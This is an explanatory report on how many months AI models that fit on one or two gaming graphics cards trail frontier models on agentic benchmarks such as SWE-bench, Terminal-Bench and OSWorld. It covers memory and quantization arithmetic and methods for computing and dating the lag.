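# How many months AI models on consumer graphics cards trail the frontier on agentic benchmarks

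## What is being compared: frontier models, small downloadable models and agentic tests

The most capable AI language models run in data centers. Smaller, weaker models that anyone can download run on the graphics cards people buy for video games, and they keep reaching scores that only the largest models had reached some months earlier. The lag is the number of months between the first frontier model to reach a score on a test and the first consumer-GPU model to reach it on the same test. A frontier model here means the most capable publicly released model at a given date, whatever its size. A consumer-GPU model is a downloadable model that runs at usable speed on one or two gaming cards, which at present means about 24 to 64 gigabytes of card memory in total. The tests of most interest are agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task and is scored on the result.

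One comparison gives an idea of the size of the lag. On 14 August 2026 Qwen, the AI model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3.8-27B. A home graphics card can run the model after quantization (storing each of its numbers with fewer bits), as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, Qwen compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released six months earlier, in February. Qwen lists the small model at 61.7 percent and Opus 4.6 at 53.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming work, and at 84.3 and 72.7 percent respectively on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer.

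The desktop comparison holds up fairly well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the same 72.7, and Qwen's previous model of this size, released in April, reached only 63.9. The programming comparison is less reliable. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran its own models on the corrected version, but used Opus 4.6's official score from the original, the 53.4 that also appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The corrections could matter a lot, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Qwen's table also lists the April model, Qwen3.6-27B, at 53.5, a tenth of a point above Opus 4.6, which at face value would cut the lag to two and a half months. Depending on how much the corrections changed Qwen's scores, small models may have matched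 Opus 4.6 in April or in August, or may not yet have done so on the original tasks. If another frontier model reached 53.4 before Opus 4.6 did, the lag is longer.

Measuring the lag in months helps someone choosing between a graphics card and a subscription, who wants to know how old a frontier model the card can match. For a company that sells access to a closed model, the lag is the length of its lead. The lag also matters to people who worry about AI running beyond anyone's control, since no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

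### Parameters, tokens and the agent loop

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The "27B" in Qwen3.8-27B means that it has 27 billion parameters. Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Qwen3.8-27B can take in roughly 256,000 tokens at once without special settings. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* equates that number with 384 printed pages, or a little under 700 tokens per page. The count varies with how a model splits text. According to Anthropic, the same input can take 35 percent more tokens in Claude Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6.

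An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Qwen3.8-27B is open-weight, but Opus 4.6 is not, so its users send text to a server and get text back without access to the parameters. Some open-weight models are far too large for any gaming card. Two days before Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen released a related model with 2.4 trillion parameters, almost ninety times as many. The lag therefore includes the time until an open-weight model of any size reaches a given score and the additional time until a small one does. Qwen3.8-27B was a strong example of a small model, ranked first by Artificial Analysis among 135 open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters.

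A model on its own only outputs text. To carry out a task, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and runs its commands. The scaffold first sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs some reasoning and then a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next command. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens. The full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the results sent to the model, is called a trajectory.

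Scaffolds range from minimal programs to commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. To compare models on equal terms, the maintainers of SWE-bench use mini-SWE-agent, which offers a bare command line and a simple loop. The choice of scaffold affects scores. On one test of command-line work, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5 percent in a neutral scaffold and 64.7 percent in OpenAI's own. That difference is larger than Opus 4.6's gain over its predecessor on the same test, so a lag computed from scores in two different scaffolds can easily be off by a model generation.

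### One repair task, from issue to passing tests

The longest-running agentic tests use real software repairs. One task comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, where a user reported an issue titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". The validator checks that a username contains only permitted characters by comparing it with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. This pattern means one or more letters, digits or listed punctuation marks, from the start of the text to the end. But in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so the validator accepts a username that ends with an invisible line break.

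The agent gets the text of the issue and the Django code from before the fix. A sensible first move is to search the code for the validator's name, which leads to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. That file has two validators that use the same pattern, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any script. Django's developers changed one line in each, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string. An agent that fixed only one validator would probably fail.

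Grading uses tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of these tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For this task, such a test would submit a name with a trailing line break and check that the code rejects it. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, and check that the agent hasn't broken something else. The agent has solved the task only if every test in both sets passes.

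### The tests of programming work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks of this kind, from 12 open-source Python projects. To select them, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 candidates from the original SWE-bench, and kept the sound ones. A score is the percentage of tasks solved, so Opus 4.6's 80.8 percent is equivalent to solving about 404 of the 500. Some evaluations leave out a few tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses 484 in its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, and some developers have used 477 or 489. Epoch expects the effect to be negligible.

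OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026 because of two larger problems, flawed tasks and memorised answers. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs or checked for behaviour not described in the issue. That is about 82 tasks, a sixth of the whole test, which suggests that a model with no prior knowledge of the answers would stall at around 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Some models do have that knowledge. Given only the identification number of the Django task above, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the two-line repair. Scores near the top of SWE-bench Verified are therefore weak evidence of skill. Flawed tasks distort comparisons less at lower scores, because both models tend to fail them, but memorised answers can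 help at any level.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to replace SWE-bench Verified. Its 731 public tasks come from past feature changes in software projects, and the agent must add the feature without breaking what already works. The tasks are longer than those in Verified, and OpenAI found memorised answers to be rarer. Frontier models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and the human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the whole test broken. Weak tests inflate scores by letting incomplete work pass, but reviewers named them as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of tasks. Most of the other faults lower scores. If Qwen found similar faults, its corrections probably raised its models' scores, which would make the lead over Opus 4.6 smaller than it looks.

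DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, is a later attempt to avoid both problems. It has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions back to the projects, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model is less likely to have been trained on them. Reference solutions average 668 lines of code, against 120 in SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve's count. The agent gets a written request and a copy of the project, with no internet access. In version 1.1, described in Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the grader applies the agent's finished changes to a clean copy of the project. It then runs hand-written checks of how the program behaves, so a solution can pass even if its function names differ from the reference. The public leaderboard runs every model four times in mini-SWE-agent and reports the share of attempts that pass. Qwen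 ran its own models in Claude Code, so the scores on its model card and on the leaderboard are not directly comparable.

### Terminal, desktop and length of task

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, such as building software or configuring a system. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a sealed-off machine, and a script checks the state of the machine afterwards. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on each task 15 times and reported an average score of 65.4 percent. With the model set to low effort, which limits how long it reasons, the score was 55.1 percent. Scores on version 2.0 are not comparable with scores on version 2.1. Qwen's model card lists Opus 4.6 at 78.2 percent on version 2.1, nearly 13 points above Anthropic's figure for 2.0. Comparing a small model's score on 2.1 with a frontier model's score on 2.0 would make the lag look much shorter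 than it is.

On OSWorld-Verified, the agent uses an Ubuntu desktop to complete tasks such as editing a document or managing files. It sees screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. A script written for each task then checks the result, and the score is the percentage of tasks completed. Anthropic allowed at most 100 actions per task and reported the first-attempt success rate averaged over five runs. Qwen doesn't list these settings for its own run, which is a minor reason for caution about the 84.3 above.

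The remaining measure, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, comes in hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it paid skilled professionals to do the work and timed them. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a human needs. In its simplest form the curve is

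p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. These times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code would be quicker. In May 2026, METR said the tasks it then had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

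### Exam-style tests

GPQA Diamond, by comparison, is an exam of 198 multiple-choice science questions, chosen so that experts in the field answer correctly and most other people do not. The model reads a question, reasons for as long as its settings allow and picks one of four answers. Its score is the percentage it gets right, and random guessing scores about 25%. MMLU-Pro works the same way but has about 12,000 questions across 14 subjects, with up to ten options each, so guessing scores closer to 10%.

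Unlike an exam question, an agentic task involves tools and files, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent of such jobs, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time will finish about 90 percent. Real agents notice many of their errors and go back to fix them, so they would finish more jobs than this calculation suggests. But a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which would barely show in exam scores, can still become a very large one over a long task.

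## Which models fit on one or two consumer cards

A model runs well on a graphics card only if it fits in the card's own memory, so the lag depends on what counts as fitting on a consumer card. A looser definition admits larger models and shortens the lag. For instance, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) runs Qwen models on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, which it describes as a consumer GPU. That card has 96 GB of memory, while NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB and its predecessor, the RTX 4090, has 24 GB. A model with 120 billion parameters can fit on the RTX PRO 6000 at 4 bits per parameter, but not on two RTX 5090s.

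### Memory for the weights

The weights usually take up most of the memory:

weight memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Qwen3.8-27B therefore needs 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Quantization to 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, and each small group of parameters shares a scale factor that sets the spacing between levels. An 8-bit scale factor for every 16 parameters raises the total storage to 4.5 bits per parameter.

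Actual files are often bigger still, because people who quantize models tend to keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is about 2.5 times smaller than the original, while the formula would give four times. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, the user bernhardbrieger reports in *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* that quantization reduced the model from 55.56 GB to 20.59 GB, or about 6 bits per parameter.

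A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory. The model card *Nex-N2-mini NVFP4* describes a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The model still takes up about 24 GB when quantized to 4 bits.

### The key-value cache

To generate a token, a model looks back over the conversation so far. The program running the model avoids repeating that work at every step by storing two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer that looks back. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with every command and every page of output in an agent's run. Its size in bytes is

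2 × L × H × D × b × T

where L is the number of layers that look back at every token, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the length of each head's key or value, b the bytes per number and T the number of tokens. Qwen lists 16 such layers for Qwen3.8-27B, with 4 key-value heads of length 256. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token takes 65,536 bytes. The cache is then 2.1 GB at 32,000 tokens and 13.1 GB at 200,000. Adding about 2 GB for the running software gives these totals:

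| Precision of the weights | Weights alone | Total at 32,000 tokens | Total at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 17.6 GB | 28.6 GB |
| 8 bits | 27 GB | 31.1 GB | 42.1 GB |
| 16 bits | 54 GB | 58.1 GB | 69.1 GB |

A 24 GB card can hold the 4-bit model for the shorter run but not for the longer one. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size and brings the longer run down to about 22 GB, which in theory just fits. The longer run wouldn't fit with bernhardbrieger's 20.59 GB file, but that version runs on a 32 GB RTX 5090 with a 160,000-token context and an 8-bit cache.

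These caches are small because 48 of the model's 64 layers keep a summary of fixed size, however long the conversation gets. 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16* gives this as the reason the earlier Qwen3.6-27B can handle 262,000 tokens on a 24 GB card. If all 64 layers stored data for every token, the cache for 200,000 tokens would take 52 GB at 16 bits, which would rule out long agent runs on a gaming card.

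### Models near the limit

A dense 27-billion-parameter model, in which every parameter is active, fits on one card at 4 bits. A second card mostly allows higher precision and longer context. Two 24 GB cards can hold Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits with 200,000 tokens of 16-bit cache, using about 44 GB, including 2 GB of overhead per card. mattbucci's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* gives settings for splitting a 4-bit version over two cards with the full 262,144-token context, for one request at a time. At 16 bits with 200,000 tokens, the model would not fit even on two RTX 5090s.

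Inkling 2 Mini, released by the American company Thinking Machines Lab on 20 November 2026, also fits. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, about 3.4 billion of them active. Most of its weights have been in a 4-bit format since training, and the last four layers are in an 8-bit format. The weights total about 20 GB, which leaves plenty of room on a 32 GB card but very little on a 24 GB one. Because the developer releases the model in this form, nobody has to compress it further to run it at home, which removes one reason it might score lower there than in published results.

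Inkling 2 Mini is also looped. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) explains that 12 of the model's 24 layers run three times for every token. The extra loops use the same weights, so they add computation but don't increase the memory needed for weights. The model uses 5.4 billion weights per token when every loop is counted. In a research version with a variable number of loops, Thinking Machines Lab found that extra loops improved results on long inputs but not on tests of factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the total number of weights.

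Mixture-of-experts models of around 120 billion parameters are harder to classify. Vultr, a cloud company, lists Qwen3.8 Flash Next at 125 billion parameters with 6 billion active, plus another 51 billion in embedding tables. Even without those tables, the weights would take about 67 GB at 4.3 bits per parameter. A home user can keep part of such a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower than a card's, and the small number of active parameters limits the slowdown. If a model has 12 billion active parameters and half of what it needs for each token, a little over 3 GB, comes from ordinary memory at 80 GB per second, it could generate at most about 25 tokens per second, which is usable. But the speed depends on the rest of the computer as much as on the card, and long inputs can take a long time to process. Epoch AI excludes this arrangement from its own estimates and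 expects that allowing it would shorten the lag modestly.

In some laptops and small desktops, the processor and graphics chip share one large memory. Thinking Machines Lab ran Inkling 2 Mini on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB. On NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, the model card *Qwen3.6 27B* reports 42 to 53 tokens per second for a 4-bit version split over two linked machines, about 1.26 times the speed of one. A pair can also hold much larger models. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists Inkling-Small at 276 billion parameters, and users in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Inkling-Small-NVFP4 on a Dual DGX Spark Cluster*, discuss running it with a context of up to about 300,000 tokens. Counting machines like these would measure the lag to home computers in general, not to gaming cards.

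### What quantization costs an agent

On exam-style tests, 4-bit versions usually score about as well as the originals. Results on agentic tests are more mixed. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* reports that after quantization to 4 bits, the model's GPQA Diamond score stayed at about 84.5 percent, but its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 54.8 to 50.2 percent, equivalent to 23 of the 500 tasks. Its score for calling functions over several turns fell from 62.3 to 58.1 percent. NVIDIA found almost no loss with the dense Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 95.4 percent at 4 bits and 95.2 at 8 on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent uses tools to handle a simulated customer's request.

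τ²-bench forgives a lot of mistakes, though. An agent can make up to ten failed tool calls before the test stops it. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran the same test at 16, 8 and 4 bits and looked at the individual calls. With Google's Gemma-4-31B, the telecom score barely moved between 16 and 4 bits, from 66.7 to 65.4 percent. Meanwhile, the share of the agent's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. When the researchers counted only runs with at most two failed calls as successes, the 4-bit version was 16.7 points behind. Qwen3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at any precision, so NVIDIA's result for it is believable. At 8 bits, Jang and colleagues found no significant loss of score in any model.

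Quantization also affects older models unevenly. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1 to 3 percent on tool use and planning, but by 10 to 15 percent on tasks such as games and simulated science experiments, where the models tested had up to about 8 billion parameters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming problems and let them run their code up to five times. None of the four models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, dropped about three points, but it started at only 13.9 percent. Devstral, a model built for agentic work, made valid tool calls on 8.7 percent of problems at 16 bits and on 1.2 percent in one 4-bit version.

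García-Carrasco and colleagues compared five quantized models with their 16-bit originals on ten software-security tasks, with three runs per task. The quantized models solved about as many tasks as the originals. The 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B and its original each succeeded in 21 of 30 runs, but the 8-bit version had four more successes on the hard tasks and four fewer on the easy ones. On one easy task, the 16-bit model often set a time limit on commands that might hang. The 8-bit model never did, and two of its three runs got stuck. With so few runs this could be chance, but the habit matters in a long task. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports from experience in a small software business that endless loops and made-up facts are most noticeable when Qwen models are compressed to fit a consumer card.

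Overall, quantizing to 8 bits probably lowers scores very little, while quantizing a current model to 4 bits probably lowers its score on an agentic test by between zero and about five points. A five-point loss can matter when the lag is only months long. Qwen reports that its 27B model gained 8.2 points on SWE-bench Pro between April and August, or about two points a month. If the 4-bit version lost 4.6 points there, as Red Hat AI's did on SWE-bench Verified, that would cancel a little over two months of progress.

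### Speed and time limits

To generate a token, the card has to read every active weight from its memory. Its maximum speed, when it handles one request at a time with ordinary decoding, is therefore its memory bandwidth divided by the gigabytes read per token. Thinking Machines Lab uses a bandwidth of 614 GB per second and 16-bit weights for its comparisons. With those figures, Qwen3.8-27B could reach at most about 11 tokens per second. Inkling 2 Mini could reach about 57, because it reads only 10.8 GB per token even with its loops. Using fewer bits per weight raises the maximum speed.

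García-Carrasco and colleagues measured 23.3 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits and 41.5 at 8 bits on the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is about as fast as an RTX 5090's. Going down to 4 bits doesn't always increase speed further, because the software has to expand the 4-bit weights before using them. With the older Qwen3.5-27B, a typical run on the hard tasks took 2,777 seconds at 16 bits, 1,508 at 8 bits and 1,574 at 4 bits.

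In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8-27B produces an average of about 110,000 tokens per task. Generating them takes 44 minutes at 41.5 tokens per second and 79 minutes at 23.3, not counting the time to read inputs and run tools. The hosted version that Artificial Analysis used took 38.2 minutes, so a fast card isn't far behind for a single task. But a company can run hundreds of tasks at once, while one card working through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified one by one, at 44 minutes each, would take 15 days. Mixture-of-experts models are much quicker. In the security study, the 35B version of Qwen3.6, which has 3 billion active parameters, solved as many of the hard tasks as the dense 27B version. Its median time was 619 seconds, compared with 4,492 for the dense version.

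Slow generation can also lower a score. García-Carrasco and colleagues stopped every run after two hours, and the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B hit that limit in 7 of its 12 runs on the hard tasks. Two of the four extra successes at 8 bits came on tasks that the 16-bit version was too slow to finish in time. Qwen allowed eight hours per task in one of its in-house tests. It also ran the model with a 256,000-token context on SWE-bench Pro, and it recommends a context of up to a million tokens for the longest work. At 16 bits, the cache for a million tokens would take 65 GB, more than the combined memory of two RTX 5090s. A model's score on a server may therefore overstate how well it does at home, even if quantization does no harm.

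### The rule used here

Epoch AI limits models to 28 billion parameters for the period of the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for that of the RTX 5090. It assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 2 GiB of overhead and a cache of 6.6 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB). For a 27B model this adds up to 22.2 GiB, just under the 22.4 GiB that Epoch counts as available on an RTX 4090. The cache allowance covers only 8,000 tokens, far too few for most agents, because Epoch based it on an older design that needs much more memory per token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 6.6 GiB of 8-bit cache holds about 216,000 tokens. Epoch's limits therefore also work for long agent runs if the model's cache uses little memory per token.

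From here on, a model counts as a consumer-GPU model if anyone can download it and it fits entirely on one or two gaming cards that were on sale when it came out. The cards must have room for the weights at about 4 bits, an 8-bit cache for 100,000 tokens and 2 GB of overhead per card, and must run the model at 10 tokens per second or more. At 10 tokens per second, a 110,000-token task takes about three hours. Models within Epoch's limits qualify, if necessary with a second card for the cache. Larger models qualify only if they fit on two cards. Two RTX 5090s can hold a model of up to roughly 90 billion parameters, counting both active and inactive ones. Results that depend on one of these larger models are identified in the text. The definition excludes workstation cards, shared-memory computers and models that also need the computer's ordinary memory.

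Few people have published agentic scores measured on gaming cards, so the comparison must also include scores that developers measured on servers. If a 16-bit model only just matches the frontier on a server, the version that runs on a card may still trail it by a month or two.

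## How a lag in months is calculated

To calculate a lag, fix a score s on one test, called the threshold, and subtract one release date from another:

L(s) = C(s) − F(s)

The lag at a given score is the number of months between the release of the first frontier model to reach that score or higher and the release of the first consumer-GPU model to do so. Each score gives only one lag, so analysts usually repeat the calculation at regular steps, for instance every five points.

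Adding O(s), the date of the first open-weight model of any size to reach the score, splits the lag into two parts:

L(s) = [O(s) − F(s)] + [C(s) − O(s)]

The first bracket is the open-weight lag and the second is the size lag.

### A worked example

On 29 July 2025 Qwen released Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. In the data that Epoch AI published with its August 2025 study of gaming cards, the first frontier model to score at least 53 was OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. It scored 55 and came out on 30 January 2025, so the lag is 5.9 months. If Qwen's model had scored 52, it would have matched OpenAI's o1, dated 5 December 2024, for a lag of 7.8 months. That one-point difference changes the lag by almost two months because frontier scores rise in jumps from one release to the next.

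The same data give these lags at wider steps, counting models that need two cards:

| Index score | First frontier model | First consumer-GPU model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 Feb 2024 | Gemma 2 27B, 24 June 2024 | 3.8 |
| 25 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B, 17 Sept 2024 | 4.2 |
| 30 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 28 Nov 2024 | 6.5 |
| 40 | o1-mini, 12 Sept 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B), 22 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
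| 45 | o1, 5 Dec 2024 | QwQ-32B, 6 March 2025 | 3.0 |
| 50 | o1, 5 Dec 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 15 July 2025 | 7.3 |
| 55 | o3-mini (high), 30 Jan 2025 | none by 6 Aug 2025 | at least 6.2 |
| 65 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | none by 6 Aug 2025 | at least 4.4 |

The six completed lags average 4.9 months and range from 3.0 to 7.3. The shortest and longest are both measured from o1. Small models passed 45 three months after o1 and took another four months to pass 50.

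Some of these lags also depend on missing results and on the hardware rule. The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 has no index score in the data. It was only five points behind Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond, so it might well have reached 20 on the index, which would make the first lag in the table 7.6 months instead of 3.8. A missing frontier result can only make a lag look too short, and a missing small-model result can only make it look too long. Epoch's one-card limit for 2024 was 28 billion parameters, which rules out Qwen2.5 32B. The first model under that limit to reach 25 was Microsoft's Phi-4 in December 2024, so applying the limit makes the lag at that score 7.0 months.

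Another method starts from the small model's own score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for open-weight models of any size. Of 324 such models, it takes the 23 that beat every earlier open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index and matches each to the earliest proprietary model with at least the same score. Applied to QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 32, this procedure gives a match with o1-mini and a lag of 2.5 months. But QwQ-32B-Preview was also the first small model to reach a score of 30, and the lag at that threshold was 6.5 months. Both numbers are correct, because 2.5 months is o1-mini's age when QwQ-32B-Preview was released, while 6.5 months is how long small models took to reach 30 after the frontier did. A lag calculated at a small model's own score can never be longer than the lags at the lower thresholds it crosses, so this method tends to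 give shorter lags.

### Looking back, looking forward and open gaps

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025. On several tests, o1-preview was the first model to pass certain thresholds, and R1 was the first open-weight model to pass them, 4.3 months later. Plotting lags over time requires choosing whether to date this lag to September or January.

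If the frontier reaches a level in September and open-weight models match it in January, the gap can be reported for either month. The backward-looking lag, dated to January, measures how old the frontier level was when open-weight models matched it. The forward-looking lag, dated to September, measures how long the new frontier level took to spread. People who worry about dangerous abilities mostly want the forward-looking lag, because they want to know how long they have, but nobody can calculate it for a new frontier model until an open-weight model catches up.

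The last two rows of the table are open gaps, because by early August 2025 the frontier had reached 55 and 65 and no consumer-GPU model had. If we dropped those rows and averaged the completed lags by the date of the frontier model, the average would seem to fall towards the present even if the true delay had never changed. For frontier levels first reached in 2025, no completed lag could be longer than about seven months, because only seven months of the year had passed. A level that was going to take a year to match could not be in the data yet.

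Statisticians face the same problem in survival studies when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep those patients in the data and record that each survived at least a given number of months. An open gap can go into an average in the same way, as a lag of at least 6.2 months for a score of 55. Backward-looking lags mostly avoid the problem because each ends with a release that has already happened.

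A chart of backward-looking lags gains a point only when a small model sets a record. If small models stopped improving, the chart would gain no more points, and its last one might still show a short lag. If a small model released in August matches a frontier model that is six months old at the time, the lag is six months. By December, if no better small model has been released, the lag has grown to ten months. Calculating the lag for every day would show that growth.

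### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

The study that supplied the data above was the first to measure the lag for consumer cards. It is by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson and is dated 15 August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which listed no newer edition in late November 2026. Epoch has since published several comparisons of open-weight and closed models, but they cover models of any size, so they don't measure the added lag from using only models small enough for a consumer card.

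Somala and Emberson collected results for about 40 small models and 25 frontier models released between mid-2023 and August 2025. They searched for the best small models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in February 2025, and in Artificial Analysis's results. When a model had several scores for the same test, they used Artificial Analysis's figure if there was one, then Epoch's. They used the developer's figure only if neither was available, because developers' figures tend to be slightly higher.

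The study used four measures. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are exam-style tests. The Artificial Analysis index includes both, so it isn't independent evidence. The fourth is LMArena's Elo rating, a chess-style score calculated from people's votes for the better of two models' answers. None of the four is a purely agentic test, so the study's results don't measure how far small models trail on long tasks that use tools. The Artificial Analysis index has since changed, and according to yaroslavvb, the June 2026 version included Terminal-Bench.

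Somala and Emberson calculated lags from trend lines rather than thresholds. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to the best frontier models' scores over time and another to the best small models' scores. They took the average distance between the lines as the lag, which was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 on LMArena. They summarised this as 6 to 12 months. S-shaped curves, which are better suited to scores that cannot exceed 100%, gave very similar results.

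The advantage of fitted lines is that no single release or data point determines the lag. But the average distance between two lines matches the current lag only if the lines are parallel, and on LMArena they weren't. Small models gained 125 Elo points a year and frontier models 80, so the fitted lag shrinks by 5.4 months for every 100-point rise in Elo. The 12.4 months is an average over a period in which the lag was changing quickly, and by August 2025 the fitted lag was probably well below it.

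A fitted line can also be extended too far. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) gives a half-joking example, in which a line through the lags of open-weight models on one benchmark reaches zero on the date in the title. Doubleword warned that one benchmark was not enough and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tests.

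Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the study's 6 to 12 months, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The study also mixes evaluators. On GPQA Diamond, the frontier scores come from Epoch's own tests, while most of the small models' scores come from Artificial Analysis.

How long a model reasons can affect the lag just as much. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 60 percent on GPQA Diamond at its ordinary reasoning setting and 62 at its high one. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 62 in January 2025. Its lag is 4.3 months if o1-mini's high setting counts. If it doesn't, the lag is 1.6 months, because the next frontier model to pass 62 was o1 in December. On agentic tests, the choice of scaffold also affects scores. In Anthropic's comparison of two scaffolds, the same model's scores differed by seven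 points.

### Many thresholds on many tests

One remedy for fragile lags is to calculate many. *How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, reports about 110 lags between open-weight models of any size and closed models, across 17 benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold every five points, starting at 5 percent. They used smaller steps on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle test where many scores lie close together. They dated every lag to the release of the open-weight model.

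The analysts decided which lags to keep. They discarded a threshold if an important model had no result on the benchmark and would probably have changed the lag a lot. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counted once. For example, a row for 35 in the table above would have added nothing, because it has the same two models as the row for 40. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions and wrote a justification for each. The analysts overruled some of them, always to include a lag that Claude had excluded. They then drew separate smoothed curves for public and private tests. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and both had grown since early 2025.

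The lag at a single threshold can overstate how far a model is behind the frontier. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could be ten months behind when it roughly equalled much newer frontier models. The model itself was less than ten months behind, but it had crossed one of the lower thresholds ten months after a frontier model first did.

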